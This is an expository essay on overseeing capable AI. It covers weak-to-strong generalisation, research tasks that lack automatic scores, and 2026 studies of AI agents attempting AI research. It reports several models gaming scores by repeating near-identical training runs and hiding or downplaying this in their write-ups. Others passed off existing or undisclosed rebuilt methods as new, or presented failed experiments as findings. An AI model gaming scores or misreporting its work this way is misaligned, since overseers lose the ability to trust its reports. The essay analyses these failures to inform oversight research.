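*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, as using weaker AI systems to supervise and align stronger ones. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. The method uses no proof; the hope is that the strong model will learn the task and not the mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, strong models often outperformed their supervisors.

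This can improve the server, but it doesn't give the user a safe test. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the strong model it trained answers 90 correctly, including the same 80. Both give the same wrong answers to the remaining ten. If the supervisor accepts only the answers it agrees with, it accepts those ten wrong answers and rejects the model's correct answers to the ten questions that only the model got right.

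The researchers can measure the improvement because they have the right answers, which a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. The same is true of a 2026 project in which AI agents improved weak-to-strong training itself and did better than a limited human effort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists that project among tasks with an automatic score.

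### Research without an automatic score

Research questions often have no score that captures a good answer, so much depends on an honest account of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows this. Two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method, which neither AI had seen, for training a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

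Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 noted during the work that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new.

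An automatic test measured performance, and the models found a way to inflate the score. There was no automatic test for whether a method was new and useful, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. Someone who relied on the write-ups could easily have accepted a method that didn't work.

The newer models' training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, without disclosing this, and Fable 5.1 started to build it but abandoned the attempt. Neither fully solved the task.

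In a more demanding test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on a Claude model, and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings, which one author called "a huge leap".

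Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own answers to the questions. However, a run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems, and the newest models may still have some of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that on real work tasks, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

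The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected their drafts in all fifteen rounds and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case such a reviewer could be used for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything, which is safe but not viable, would have done just as well. To find out whether the AI reviewer is viable, someone would have to give it good papers too.

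Human reviewers are not a very reliable test either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, authors could judge with more confidence because they had spent months on the same questions, but few users have access to such experts.

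### How far checking can go

Many proposals for overseeing AI rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, and a good deal of evidence supports this. No human can tell a top Go program which move to make, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won, and that was enough to train programs far beyond human ability. Proof checkers play the same role in mathematics. In software, models increasingly write the tests as well as the code. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, concludes that AI can already automate a major component of AI research and development.

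The set of goals that can be tested can also grow. Shamir's theorem extended it to all of PSPACE, and recent work on debate adds some questions of human judgement. A project that can't be tested as a whole may still contain many parts that can, as the engineering in both 2026 studies did.

The opposing view is that the most important goals are the hardest to test. A government that asks a model to draft a law wants good effects over decades, and a company that asks a model to design its successor wants a system that will remain safe in untested situations. The results come late, a failure may be irreversible, and people may disagree about what counts as success. A user can replace such a goal with one that is easier to measure, but the model may then satisfy the measure and miss the original goal. Li and colleagues note that models often cheat when a training environment has even slight faults,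 and that some have then behaved dishonestly in unrelated tasks.

Both views can be right, because the first is about how often a test exists and the second is about where tests are missing. Fast progress requires only that enough valuable goals have a test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, AI could greatly speed up its own development using existing tests. Developers would then have more capable models, but still no safe way to test whether those models will behave well where nobody can check them.
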